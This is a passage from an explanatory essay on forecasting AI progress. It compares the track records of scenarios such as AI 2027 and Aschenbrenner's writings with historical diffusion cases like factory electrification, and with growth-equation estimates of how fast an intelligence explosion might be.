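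In November, after METR reported on the speed of AI development inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its own forecasts, which come from a separate mathematical model, sharply earlier. It now thinks AI able to automate all AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below half and complains that many people were only catching up with what the companies had been telling them for months. The revision brought the project back to the scenario's dates. Its members had moved their forecasts later during 2025, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029.

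Stretching the calendar in this way assumes that *AI 2027* has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. The 2025 chapter supports that assumption fairly well. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, while coding agents would quietly change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both predictions broadly correct. But the scenario was wrong about how close the race between companies would be. It gives its fictional leader, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at two months at most. That error could matter a great deal later, because a company with a lead of a few weeks may feel less able than one with a nine-month lead to stop and check its systems.

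The calculation also assumes a steady pace, while the scenario describes progress that speeds itself up. Mowshowitz points out that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when things happen. He therefore thinks that planning on the decisive events coming in 2027 is as bad as planning on them not coming then.

Kokotajlo gives another reason for caution about his own record. He suggests measuring how far ahead a scenario looks by the number of technological transitions it covers rather than the number of years. "What 2026 Looks Like" goes from programs that predict text to programs that generate it, then to chains of thought and agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more transitions, including large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. When Collier asked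 how much his earlier success should raise her confidence in the later story, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

### Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024

In "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that companies would spend enormous sums on chips and power to get there. The spending forecast has held up well enough that Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* credits him with more or less predicting the current building boom.

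The more startling predictions are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) leaves open the prediction about AI researchers, because models coded very well but had not yet carried out research from start to finish on their own. It also leaves open the prediction that the American government would launch a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The predictions of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and of a decisive advantage in the 2030s for whoever has superintelligence, are also pending.

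The scorecard gives Aschenbrenner no credit for his rough forecast that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026 OpenAI's annual rate was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19–20 billion, and even the most generous estimate of the industry total was about $60 billion. This verdict was soon out of date. In December, Hindustan Times described $1.2 trillion as 15 times Anthropic's current rate, which puts that rate at about $80 billion. Even if OpenAI had not grown since the spring, the two companies together would have passed $100 billion. Revenue seems to have reached Aschenbrenner's figure some months later than he forecast, which looks like a large error at any given moment because revenue can quadruple in well under a year.

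### Which kinds of prediction did worst

The scenarios and their scorecards cover enough ground to compare predictions by subject.

| Subject | Roughly as forecast | Wrong or badly timed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Chatbots, chains of thought and agents, in about the right years | Coding scores in 2025; agents trained on games |
| Money | Training runs costing over $100 million by 2023; OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Valuations in 2025; Aschenbrenner's date for $100 billion in revenue |
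| Chips | Growth in total computing power | An end to the shortage in 2024; quick construction of factories |
| Uses | Coding agents; AI assistants in 2026 | Chatbots as partners in video games |
| Politics | American limits on chips for China, though two years earlier than forecast | A flood of effective AI propaganda; far more AI-enabled censorship |
| Public reaction | Discontent with chatbots that deny having feelings | Liberals and conservatives on separate versions of the internet |

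Predictions about politics and public reaction were the least accurate. The reader who graded the 2021 essay also had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society, and that it had been too cautious about capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar pattern in a survey of forecasters. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two and overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public mind.

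Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In his story, governments, parties and companies use AI to produce far more propaganda between 2024 and 2026 and to hide what they don't want people to read. People respond by retreating to platforms run by their own side, until each camp has its own technology and a coalition led by Mormons has its own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and plenty of people on the left stayed. Some groups did get their own platforms, such as Gab, Truth Social and Bluesky, but building them didn't require AI.

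Kokotajlo's best explanation is that he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies leaned openly to the left and moderated posts accordingly. He assumed that they would keep doing this with better tools and that their opponents would leave. Instead the practice became unfashionable, and some of the companies sided with Donald Trump. Popper described this danger of relying on trends. The growth of computing power was also a trend, but many companies had strong reasons to keep it going, while a change of political fashion was enough to end the trend in moderation.

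The technology also proved harder to use for this purpose than many people had feared. Collier notes that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and that companies have had trouble giving a model a partisan slant. A Chinese developer told her that even Chinese models have only a crude official layer on top of views that come from much the same training text as other models use. To train a model to persuade, a company would also have to measure whether its users had changed their minds, quickly enough to use the result in training.

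Some of the apparent failure may be due to poor measurement. Coding scores are public, but only the people who run networks of fake accounts know how many accounts they have and what those accounts achieve, and they don't publish that information. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted. He catches himself reading Reddit comments to find out what ordinary people think, a habit that fake accounts could easily exploit.

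Collier suggested another pattern, that people who expect rapid progress in AI underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo agreed about chip factories but rejected the general claim. His essay had predicted that by 2026 there would be no self-driving cars and no economic growth from AI, and that only hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, fewer than do. He thinks he, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread.

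### The quarrel over gold and houses

Predictions about society are weak, and this matters more as forecasters make more ambitious ones. After writing the essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name, and on 24 November 2026 he sent its investors a 167-page letter. According to Pplware's *Ouro em risco de queda história?* (2026), he expects AI to do half of the research at the leading laboratories by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November, with full superintelligence in 2028. He also predicts that more than $500 trillion of wealth will be created and about $500 trillion will disappear.

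The letter names Nvidia, gold and property as losers. Independent en Español's *La superinteligencia artificial hará que el oro pierda todo su valor* reports his view that Nvidia engineers' skill at designing AI chips will become as obsolete as mathematicians' skills, and that the company can't survive in its present form for more than a few years if AI keeps improving itself. He predicts that gold will lose its value because AI will make asteroid mining profitable, by the end of this decade according to that article and in the early 2030s according to Pplware. He also expects property prices to fall because robots will build houses cheaply. In Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, he estimates that an hour of a robot's physical labour now costs $22 and expects this to drop eventually to $1. He recommends buying the *Mona Lisa*, whose value he says no machine can reproduce, but regrets that France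 is not selling it.

These forecasts depend on much more than superintelligence arriving on time. For asteroid mining to ruin the price of gold, somebody must find an asteroid with plenty of gold, bring the metal back for less than it now costs to mine on Earth, and avoid being stopped by a government. Suppose each of these three steps has a 70 per cent chance once superintelligence exists, and superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. The forecast then has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Many commodity strategists expect gold to rise in the meantime, because they think technology shares will fall and investors will want a safe investment.

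The argument about property has a simpler gap, which is that a house's price includes the land under it, and robots can't manufacture land. If the building accounts for half the price and robots cut its cost by 80 per cent, the price falls by 40 per cent. In a city where land makes up most of the price, the price falls much less, and it might rise if people became richer. Hindustan Times makes the same objection when it asks whether people will stop wanting to live near one another.

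Technology and prices are only loosely connected, as the losses at Aschenbrenner's own fund had shown that year. He had turned $100 million into tens of billions by betting on the AI boom, but in July 2026 the fund fell to 67 per cent below its June high. Its shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia lost more than half their value, and some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50 per cent. AI was still improving, but other investors had changed their minds about what the improvement was worth, and the fund had taken on too much risk to wait for them to reconsider. In reply to the letter, Musk agreed that superintelligence and robots would far surpass all human activity, but said that the exact timing of an investment still matters enormously.

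Aschenbrenner also has a personal and financial interest in the letter's predictions. He forecasts that Anthropic will be the most profitable company in the world by the end of 2027. Anthropic is one of the fund's largest holdings, and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. His predictions may still be right, but readers should want more evidence than they would from someone without such an interest.

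In December 2026 Altman, who agrees that superintelligence is near, said he doubts anyone who both gives a date for it and claims to know "exactly what's gonna happen with the economy". The record of the earlier scenarios supports his doubt, because they were most accurate about what machines would be able to do, while the letter's boldest claims are about how investors, builders and governments will respond.

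The letter does allow for this in one forecast, which puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 at $1.2 trillion if development continues freely and $420 billion if governments impose heavy restrictions. Aschenbrenner's estimate thus varies by a factor of nearly three depending on a political decision that his model of the technology can't predict.

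## The view that institutions, markets and culture decide the pace and the uses

Aschenbrenner allows for government policy, but other writers think governments, firms, markets and habits largely decide how fast an invention changes the world and what people do with it. On their view, a forecaster needs to know much more than what the machines can do.

In 1998, Max More put the economic version of this view to Vinge, predicting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought computer scientists were more likely than economists to expect everything to change within days or weeks.

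Suppose engineers build a mind as capable as a person but far faster. It can plan an experiment in a second, but if the experiment involves growing cells for three weeks, it still has to wait for the result. It also needs money, and people, companies and other machines to act on its ideas, most of them much slower than it is. Max More thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring swift improvements but no sharp break. He expected much the same of minds greater than ours. They would join the existing economy and speed it up somewhat, but would mostly work at the pace of the organisations around them, so even if they were invented suddenly, their effects would be gradual.

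More made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots, where physical changes would not have to wait for people. This is a large concession, because a superintelligence might design the robots itself. It would then depend on slower human partners only until the robots were built.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a related point in the same discussion. Any singularity, he wrote, "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and there always is one, because nothing works perfectly. Suppose, for example, that the level of technology x grows at a rate equal to its own square:

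dx/dt = x²

Starting from 1, x becomes infinite at time 1. Now add a small drag:

dx/dt = x² − 0.01x³

The two terms cancel when x reaches 100, so x levels off there. A drag 10,000 times weaker would also keep x from becoming infinite, but x would level off at a million. Friction does rule out a literal infinity, as Benford says, but Vinge never expected one, and the argument doesn't show whether the ceiling is 100 or a million.

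Benford also expected most of humanity to take no part. He thought a small group might advance beyond everyone else's view but would still need power supplies and protection from "outraged humanity". To command physical power, it would have to deal with the people it had left behind. Vinge, however, thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind.

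### Whether the gains would spread

Anders Sandberg asked in 1998 whether such a group could leave everyone else behind. People who adopt a useful technology early are better placed to get the next one, so if knowledge grows faster than it spreads, the gaps between groups will widen. Researchers in poor countries already had trouble affording the journals in their fields. But trade and open publication let latecomers catch up, sometimes by skipping a stage. Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but by 1998 it was too common there to be a mark of wealth.

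The gap between leader and follower depends on both the delay and the speed of improvement. Suppose one country's technology doubles in power every ten years and another country follows ten years behind. The follower's technology is always half as powerful as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to one year and the delay stays at ten, it is 1/1,024 as powerful. Technology would have to spread ten times as fast to keep the follower at half.

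Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. An AI that could serve as a specialist in any field would weaken this argument considerably. He also pointed out that the United States had nuclear weapons first and could not stop others from building them. Vinge expected geography to matter less, and imagined rich and poor worlds side by side, perhaps "city block by city block".

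### Why the electric motor took forty years

One of More's examples was the computer, which businesses had used for decades before their productivity visibly improved. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David had already compared that delay with an earlier one, during the electrification of American factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners had to put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth. According to the History News Network, the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric one but changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved.

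Many factories then adopted "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine. Owners could now remove the shafts and the heavy walls that had supported them. They could build on a single floor, place the machines in the order in which the work moved, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that the savings in energy mattered less than the extra output that industry got from its workers and equipment.

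The light bulb dates from 1879 and the first power stations from 1881. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. The factory share passed 50 per cent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compared what happened to total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, in American and British manufacturing:

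| Country | Growth per year before electrification took hold | Growth per year afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.7% (1889–1909) | 5.3% (1919–1929) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) |

Manufacturers whose productivity grows 0.7 per cent a year get about 7 per cent more from the same resources after a decade, compared with 68 per cent more at 5.3 per cent a year.

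The delay had several causes, few of them to do with motors. The old factories still worked, so scrapping them was unprofitable. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes let power companies escape regulation by individual towns and build regional networks. Then war and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages rose to 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer. David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s came from these changes in the labour market combined with the new factories. Even complete knowledge of motors would not have let an engineer in 1899 foresee the war or the immigration laws.

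Britain electrified later than the United States but caught up quickly. Parliament created a central electricity board in 1926, contractors built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Productivity still rose much less than in the United States. David and Wright suspect that schooling was part of the reason, since American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. But Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, and comparing two countries cannot separate these causes. The changes that both countries shared are easier to attribute to electricity. For instance, most or all branches of manufacturing in each country came to need less equipment for each unit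 of output.

Steam was slower still. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity.

### The same delay with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989, while computers were spreading through offices.

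David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, uses the history of the electric motor to explain the slowdown in output per hour. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits, which usually take decades to put in place. He and Wright estimated that computers in the late 1980s had got about as far as electric motors had in American factories around 1900. Some economists blamed bad statistics for the slowdown, since output is hard to measure in services such as finance, which were growing. David accepted that the statistics missed some of the improvement, but he calculated that the growth of such industries could explain only about 12 per cent of the slowdown.

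American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, but David and Wright had warned against using the history of the electric motor to predict when computers would have their effects, because the path still depended on decisions firms and governments had not yet made.

David calls the mistake that enthusiasts tend to make "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. They see the distant result clearly but not the obstacles on the way to it. Electrical engineers in the early twentieth century were better forecasters than most of the people in Rosenberg's examples, because they had a good idea of what an electrified factory would be like, but they were wrong about when it would arrive.

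But slow change makes some forecasts easier. Anyone who knew in 1905 how many steam-driven factories were usable could have predicted that most factory power in 1910 would still not be electric.

### The bicycle and the people who wanted it

David's history is mainly about pace. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in a 1984 paper that society also decides what an invention turns into. Their best-known example is the bicycle.

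The standard bicycle of the 1870s seated the rider high above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, and because riding it well impressed people. For older men, and for women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, it was unsafe. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". Different groups saw different problems in the same object, and designers who listened to different groups built different machines, including tricycles and bicycles with smaller front wheels. It took about 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, for "bicycle" to mean the low machine with a chain and air-filled tyres to everyone.

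The purpose of the air tyre also changed. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind the vibration, made fun of the tyre, and some engineers thought it ugly. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the racers came to see it as a way to go faster.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. A determinist would say that the low bicycle won because it was the better machine, so a good enough engineer could have predicted it. Pinch and Bijker would reply that "better" depends on the user, since a young man who wanted to show off did not count danger as a defect. If they are right, predicting a technology's final form requires knowing, besides the engineering, which groups will matter, what they will want and whose complaints the designers will listen to. Kokotajlo's record suggests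 that these social factors are harder to forecast than the technology.

Society did choose among bicycle designs, but physics made some of them much better than others. On the high machine the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the circumference of the wheel. With a wheel 1.5 metres across, that is π × 1.5, or about 4.7 metres. A chain that turns the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals covers the same distance with a wheel half the size. Once manufacturers could make good chains, riders could have the speed without the danger of the high wheel. Someone who understood this in 1880 could have given the low bicycle a good chance, whichever group of customers prevailed. Racers came round to the air tyre because it won races, which had little to do with how anyone interpreted it.

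### When competition overrides choice

Vinge thought societies would have little choice about superhuman intelligence. In the 1993 essay, he argued that all advances in automation bring such strong economic, military or even artistic advantages that laws or customs against these advances would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". He expected work towards superhuman intelligence to continue even if every government feared the result.

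Vinge also had an answer to delays like the one David described, though he gave it in reply to Sandberg. In the past, advanced countries had been slow to replace expensive old infrastructure. Vinge expected new technology to become so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, whatever they had spent on the old kind. This is partly true of software, which a firm can start using without altering its buildings. But the motor was also fairly easy to install. Rearranging the factory and its workers around it took much longer, and easy installation does not remove that kind of work.

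In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how competition could make technology look like an independent force, through a mechanism he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies can choose their technologies and institutions, but those whose choices leave them poorer or weaker than their rivals end up copying the rivals, losing influence or being conquered. Eventually only the arrangements that competition favours remain, even if few people wanted them. Dafoe therefore thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales, since a historian studying one invention over a few years sees people arguing and choosing, but a comparison of many societies over centuries shows them converging.

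Japan illustrates how military rivalry can limit a society's freedom to reject new technology. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and could neglect new weapons because no rival was pressing them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades a new government had built railways, modern factories and a conscript army. Custom and taste had much more influence over the bicycle, because a country's preference for one design over another did not affect its ability to win wars.

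The pressure also depends on how quickly a country that refuses a technology falls behind. If a rival's economy grows 1 per cent a year faster than yours, it takes about 70 years to double in size relative to yours, compared with about seven years if it grows 10 per cent faster. A country could keep refusing for a lifetime in the first case, but in the second, today's politicians would have to answer for the decision. Many countries forbid human cloning and lose nothing obvious to their rivals. A ban on a technology that gave a rival better weapons within months would be much harder to maintain.

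In Vinge's worst case, two states are each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly advanced technology and take enormous risks in the final hours. He thought this might be an extinction event.

Forecasters who use Dafoe's account can expect the most pressure to adopt AI in weapons, intelligence work and industries with strong foreign competitors. They can expect more successful resistance in schools or courts, where a country can refuse AI without soon losing ground to a rival. The account is much less useful for predicting dates. American manufacturers competed fiercely in 1900, but electrification still took them decades, because for most of that time a competitor with an old factory was not at much of a disadvantage.

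### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the history of slow diffusion to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They rejected technological determinism and a fast takeoff, and considered the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

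Their argument separates four stages of AI progress that people often run together. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users find uses for the product, such as making their own simple apps. Finally, people adapt to it, perhaps by coming to expect software tailored to each of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so adaptation does not speed up in proportion to improvements in models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay between product and widespread use to be especially long where mistakes could kill people.

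They described this as the median outcome and did not try to look beyond it. They wrote that it would have been useful, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, to think about what an industrial world would be like but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They therefore also have a prediction horizon, but it comes after a long period of change that people can follow and prepare for, whereas Vinge put his at the arrival of greater-than-human minds.

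Even slow change may be unpredictable in its details. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to cars and social media, whose effects on society came from complicated interactions between people and technology. They think people usually cannot work out such effects from the technology's logic alone, which is close to Pinch and Bijker's conclusion.

The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Unlike the electric motors in David's history, a sufficiently capable AI could help design the workplaces it needed, retrain the workers and write their new contracts, so the slow part of the process might also speed up. New firms organised around AI from the start might also replace old ones before those had finished reorganising. Owners, employees and regulators would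 still have to agree to much of this, and nobody knows how much of the forty years was spent working out what to do and how much was spent getting people to do it.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) to announce STABL, a research organisation that would study what holds back the effects of AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it their first research question. They doubt that current tests measure it well, because most use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

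They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They call the belief that superintelligence will overcome these limits "technological determinism". They see it both in the heads of AI companies and in some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

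Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic answers that faster drug discovery will not help much because clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are an obstacle but ask whether they have to remain one, for instance whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing. If regulators allowed that, a forecast that predicted the drugs correctly but assumed today's trials could be wrong by years about when patients would get them.

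## Whether the speed of the change can be calculated beforehand

The speed of the change affects how much forecasters can learn while it happens. Someone who revises a forecast every quarter has about 40 chances to correct it if the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI takes ten years, and none if it takes two months. People who began with a bad theory could therefore still end up with a good one in a slow takeoff, but would have to be right beforehand in a fast one. Regulators are in the same position. If they have ten years to rethink clinical trials, they can watch the first AI-designed drugs go through, see what goes wrong and change the rules again, which they cannot do in two months.

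Institutional obstacles like those More described mainly delay the use of inventions. AI research takes place largely on computers at a few companies, so it could speed up long before hospitals or factories do. How much it speeds up depends on how much each advance in AI helps produce the next, which several groups have tried to estimate.

### The growth equation

Let I stand for the capability of AI, with a value of 1 today, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its current level:

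dI/dt = kI^p

Here k sets the initial pace and p says how strongly progress feeds on itself. If p is 0, better AI does nothing to help make still better AI. If p is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The solutions are

I = e^(kt) when p = 1

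I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise

The table shows the results when k is 0.5 a year.

| p | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | about 1,000 | infinite |

In the last row, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.05t. It reaches zero at 20 years, and because its exponent is negative, I becomes infinite.

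No real quantity would become infinite, because chips, electricity or useful ideas would run out first. The equation must have stopped describing the world by the date at which it gives infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. It matched the past well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade, and a little over eight billion people were alive on that date.

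Some economists reject any p above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge, which nobody can have. Sandberg thinks that goes too far, because an equation can describe growth accurately for decades and fail only near the end. He quotes a paper that treats such infinities as signs of "an important transition or change of regime". On that reading, the equation might predict roughly when a singularity will come, but not what will follow it.

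Even the date is hard to predict, because a small error in p can change the forecast by decades. Raising p from 1.05 to 1.2 brings the infinity forward from year 40 to year ten. Early data hardly help, because after two years the three rows of the table differ by about 10 per cent, which is less than the error in any existing measure of AI's capability.

Capability also has no natural unit. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every year, and a test awards ten points for each doubling. Efficiency then grows exponentially while test scores rise in a straight line, although both describe the same machines. A value of p estimated on one scale can't be used on the other.

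### When the easy improvements run out

Hanson objected in 1998 that people make the easy improvements first. A more intelligent mind is better at finding ways to improve itself, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not show which effect is larger.

Self-improvement can stop after one step, as it does with an optimising compiler. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a machine, and an optimising one produces instructions that run faster. If a programmer runs it on its own code, the result is a faster compiler. But the faster compiler makes the same translations as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

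Hanson's objection fits easily into the growth equation. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to I, and that the effort needed for each further 1 per cent of improvement grows in proportion to I^d. Then

p = 2 − d

If improvements never get harder, d is 0 and p is 2. If doubling capability also doubles the difficulty of the next improvement, d is 1 and growth is only exponential. Hanson is almost certainly right that d is above 0, but growth slows down only if d is above 1. His objection therefore shows that someone must measure the difficulty, but it does not rule out an explosion.

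Several weak feedbacks can also add up. Sandberg describes an economic model in which the number of researchers stays fixed, while knowledge and equipment both help produce more knowledge. If the exponent for knowledge is 0.6, knowledge alone gives slowing growth. If the exponent for equipment is also 0.6, and part of the growing output pays for new equipment, the two together have the same effect as a p of 1.2.

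Hanson later looked for evidence in the history of the whole economy. He described it as a series of growth modes, periods in which world output doubled at a roughly steady rate, separated by fairly sudden changes of pace. His essay "Economics of the Singularity" (2008) gives approximately these figures:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of the world economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
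| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | n/a |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If another growth mode began with a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double in three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

These figures are good evidence against treating today's growth rate as a natural maximum. A farmer in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous 5,000 years would have badly underestimated growth over the next 300. But the figures are a poor guide to when another transition would happen or how large it would be, because there have been only two, and economists infer the output of hunter-gatherers mostly from rough population estimates.

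The same history also fits a different theory. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, more people produce more inventions, and the inventions feed more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is the growth equation with p equal to 2, and it gives a single smooth curve with no separate modes. Hanson's version implies that growth in the next period will be very fast but steady, whereas Kremer's curve grows toward infinity. Because the historical data fit both, they can't be used to determine what growth after a singularity would look like.

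### The part that stays slow

A process with several steps can't go faster than its slowest step allows. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on thinking and programming and ten on waiting for experiments to run. AI then makes the thinking and programming 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the ten days remain, so the speed-up of the whole project is

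1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

If AI made 90 per cent of the work on a project a million times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 10 times as fast. If AI instead made 99 per cent of the work 1,000 times faster, the project would go about 91 times as fast.

By Anthropic's own figures, its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving only his own opinion, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model he tried, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

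A gain in each researcher's output is different from a gain in the speed of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a fourfold gain should mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its whole technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Even if they were, experiments would still need the same chips for the same number of hours.

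However, this calculation sets a firm limit only while people keep working in the same way, and bottlenecks can shrink. If AI chose experiments so well that the project above needed only half as many, the wait would fall to five days and the whole project would go almost 20 times as fast. Researchers call this skill "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, design informative experiments and learn from the results.

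### Two estimates of the feedback

"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, estimates how a software explosion might go if the supply of chips stayed fixed. The estimate depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Since r is the reciprocal of the difficulty exponent, p = 2 − 1/r, and growth accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also had to guess how much the first fully automated research would speed up progress and how far software was from its ultimate limits. They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more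 than ten years would.

Davidson and Houlden estimated r from past improvements in efficiency, made while researchers were getting more chips for experiments each year. If the additional chips caused some of those improvements, their estimate is too high for a world in which the supply of chips is fixed.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that the group released in December of that year, makes other criticisms. Its developers think research taste is a better thing to measure than efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden convert into a number of extra workers. They also include growth in the supply of chips. Their model has three stages:

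1. AI takes over all coding. The model extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts it for changes in chips, staff and automation.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. The project calls this a "superhuman AI researcher", and a company that had one could do without human researchers.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or the limits of what is possible.

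The model runs many simulations with different settings. Some went from the end of the second stage to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion died out and further progress required more chips. In the middle case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 per cent they sped up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

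One can convert these results into values of p. The two groups measure different things, so the comparison is approximate. The last column uses an invented figure of six months for the first doubling and ignores the limits of software.

| Estimate | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, low | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long | thousands of years |
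| AI Futures Project, middle case | 0.7 | 20% longer | 13 years |
| Forethought, central | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| Model behind *AI 2027* | 1.5 | 30% shorter | 19 months |
| Forethought, high | 1.7 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

Informed people who looked at much the same history thus reached estimates both above and below 1. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when coding would be automated. Even the date for full automation of coding moved back five years, to 2034, when he extended METR's trend exponentially rather than faster than exponentially.

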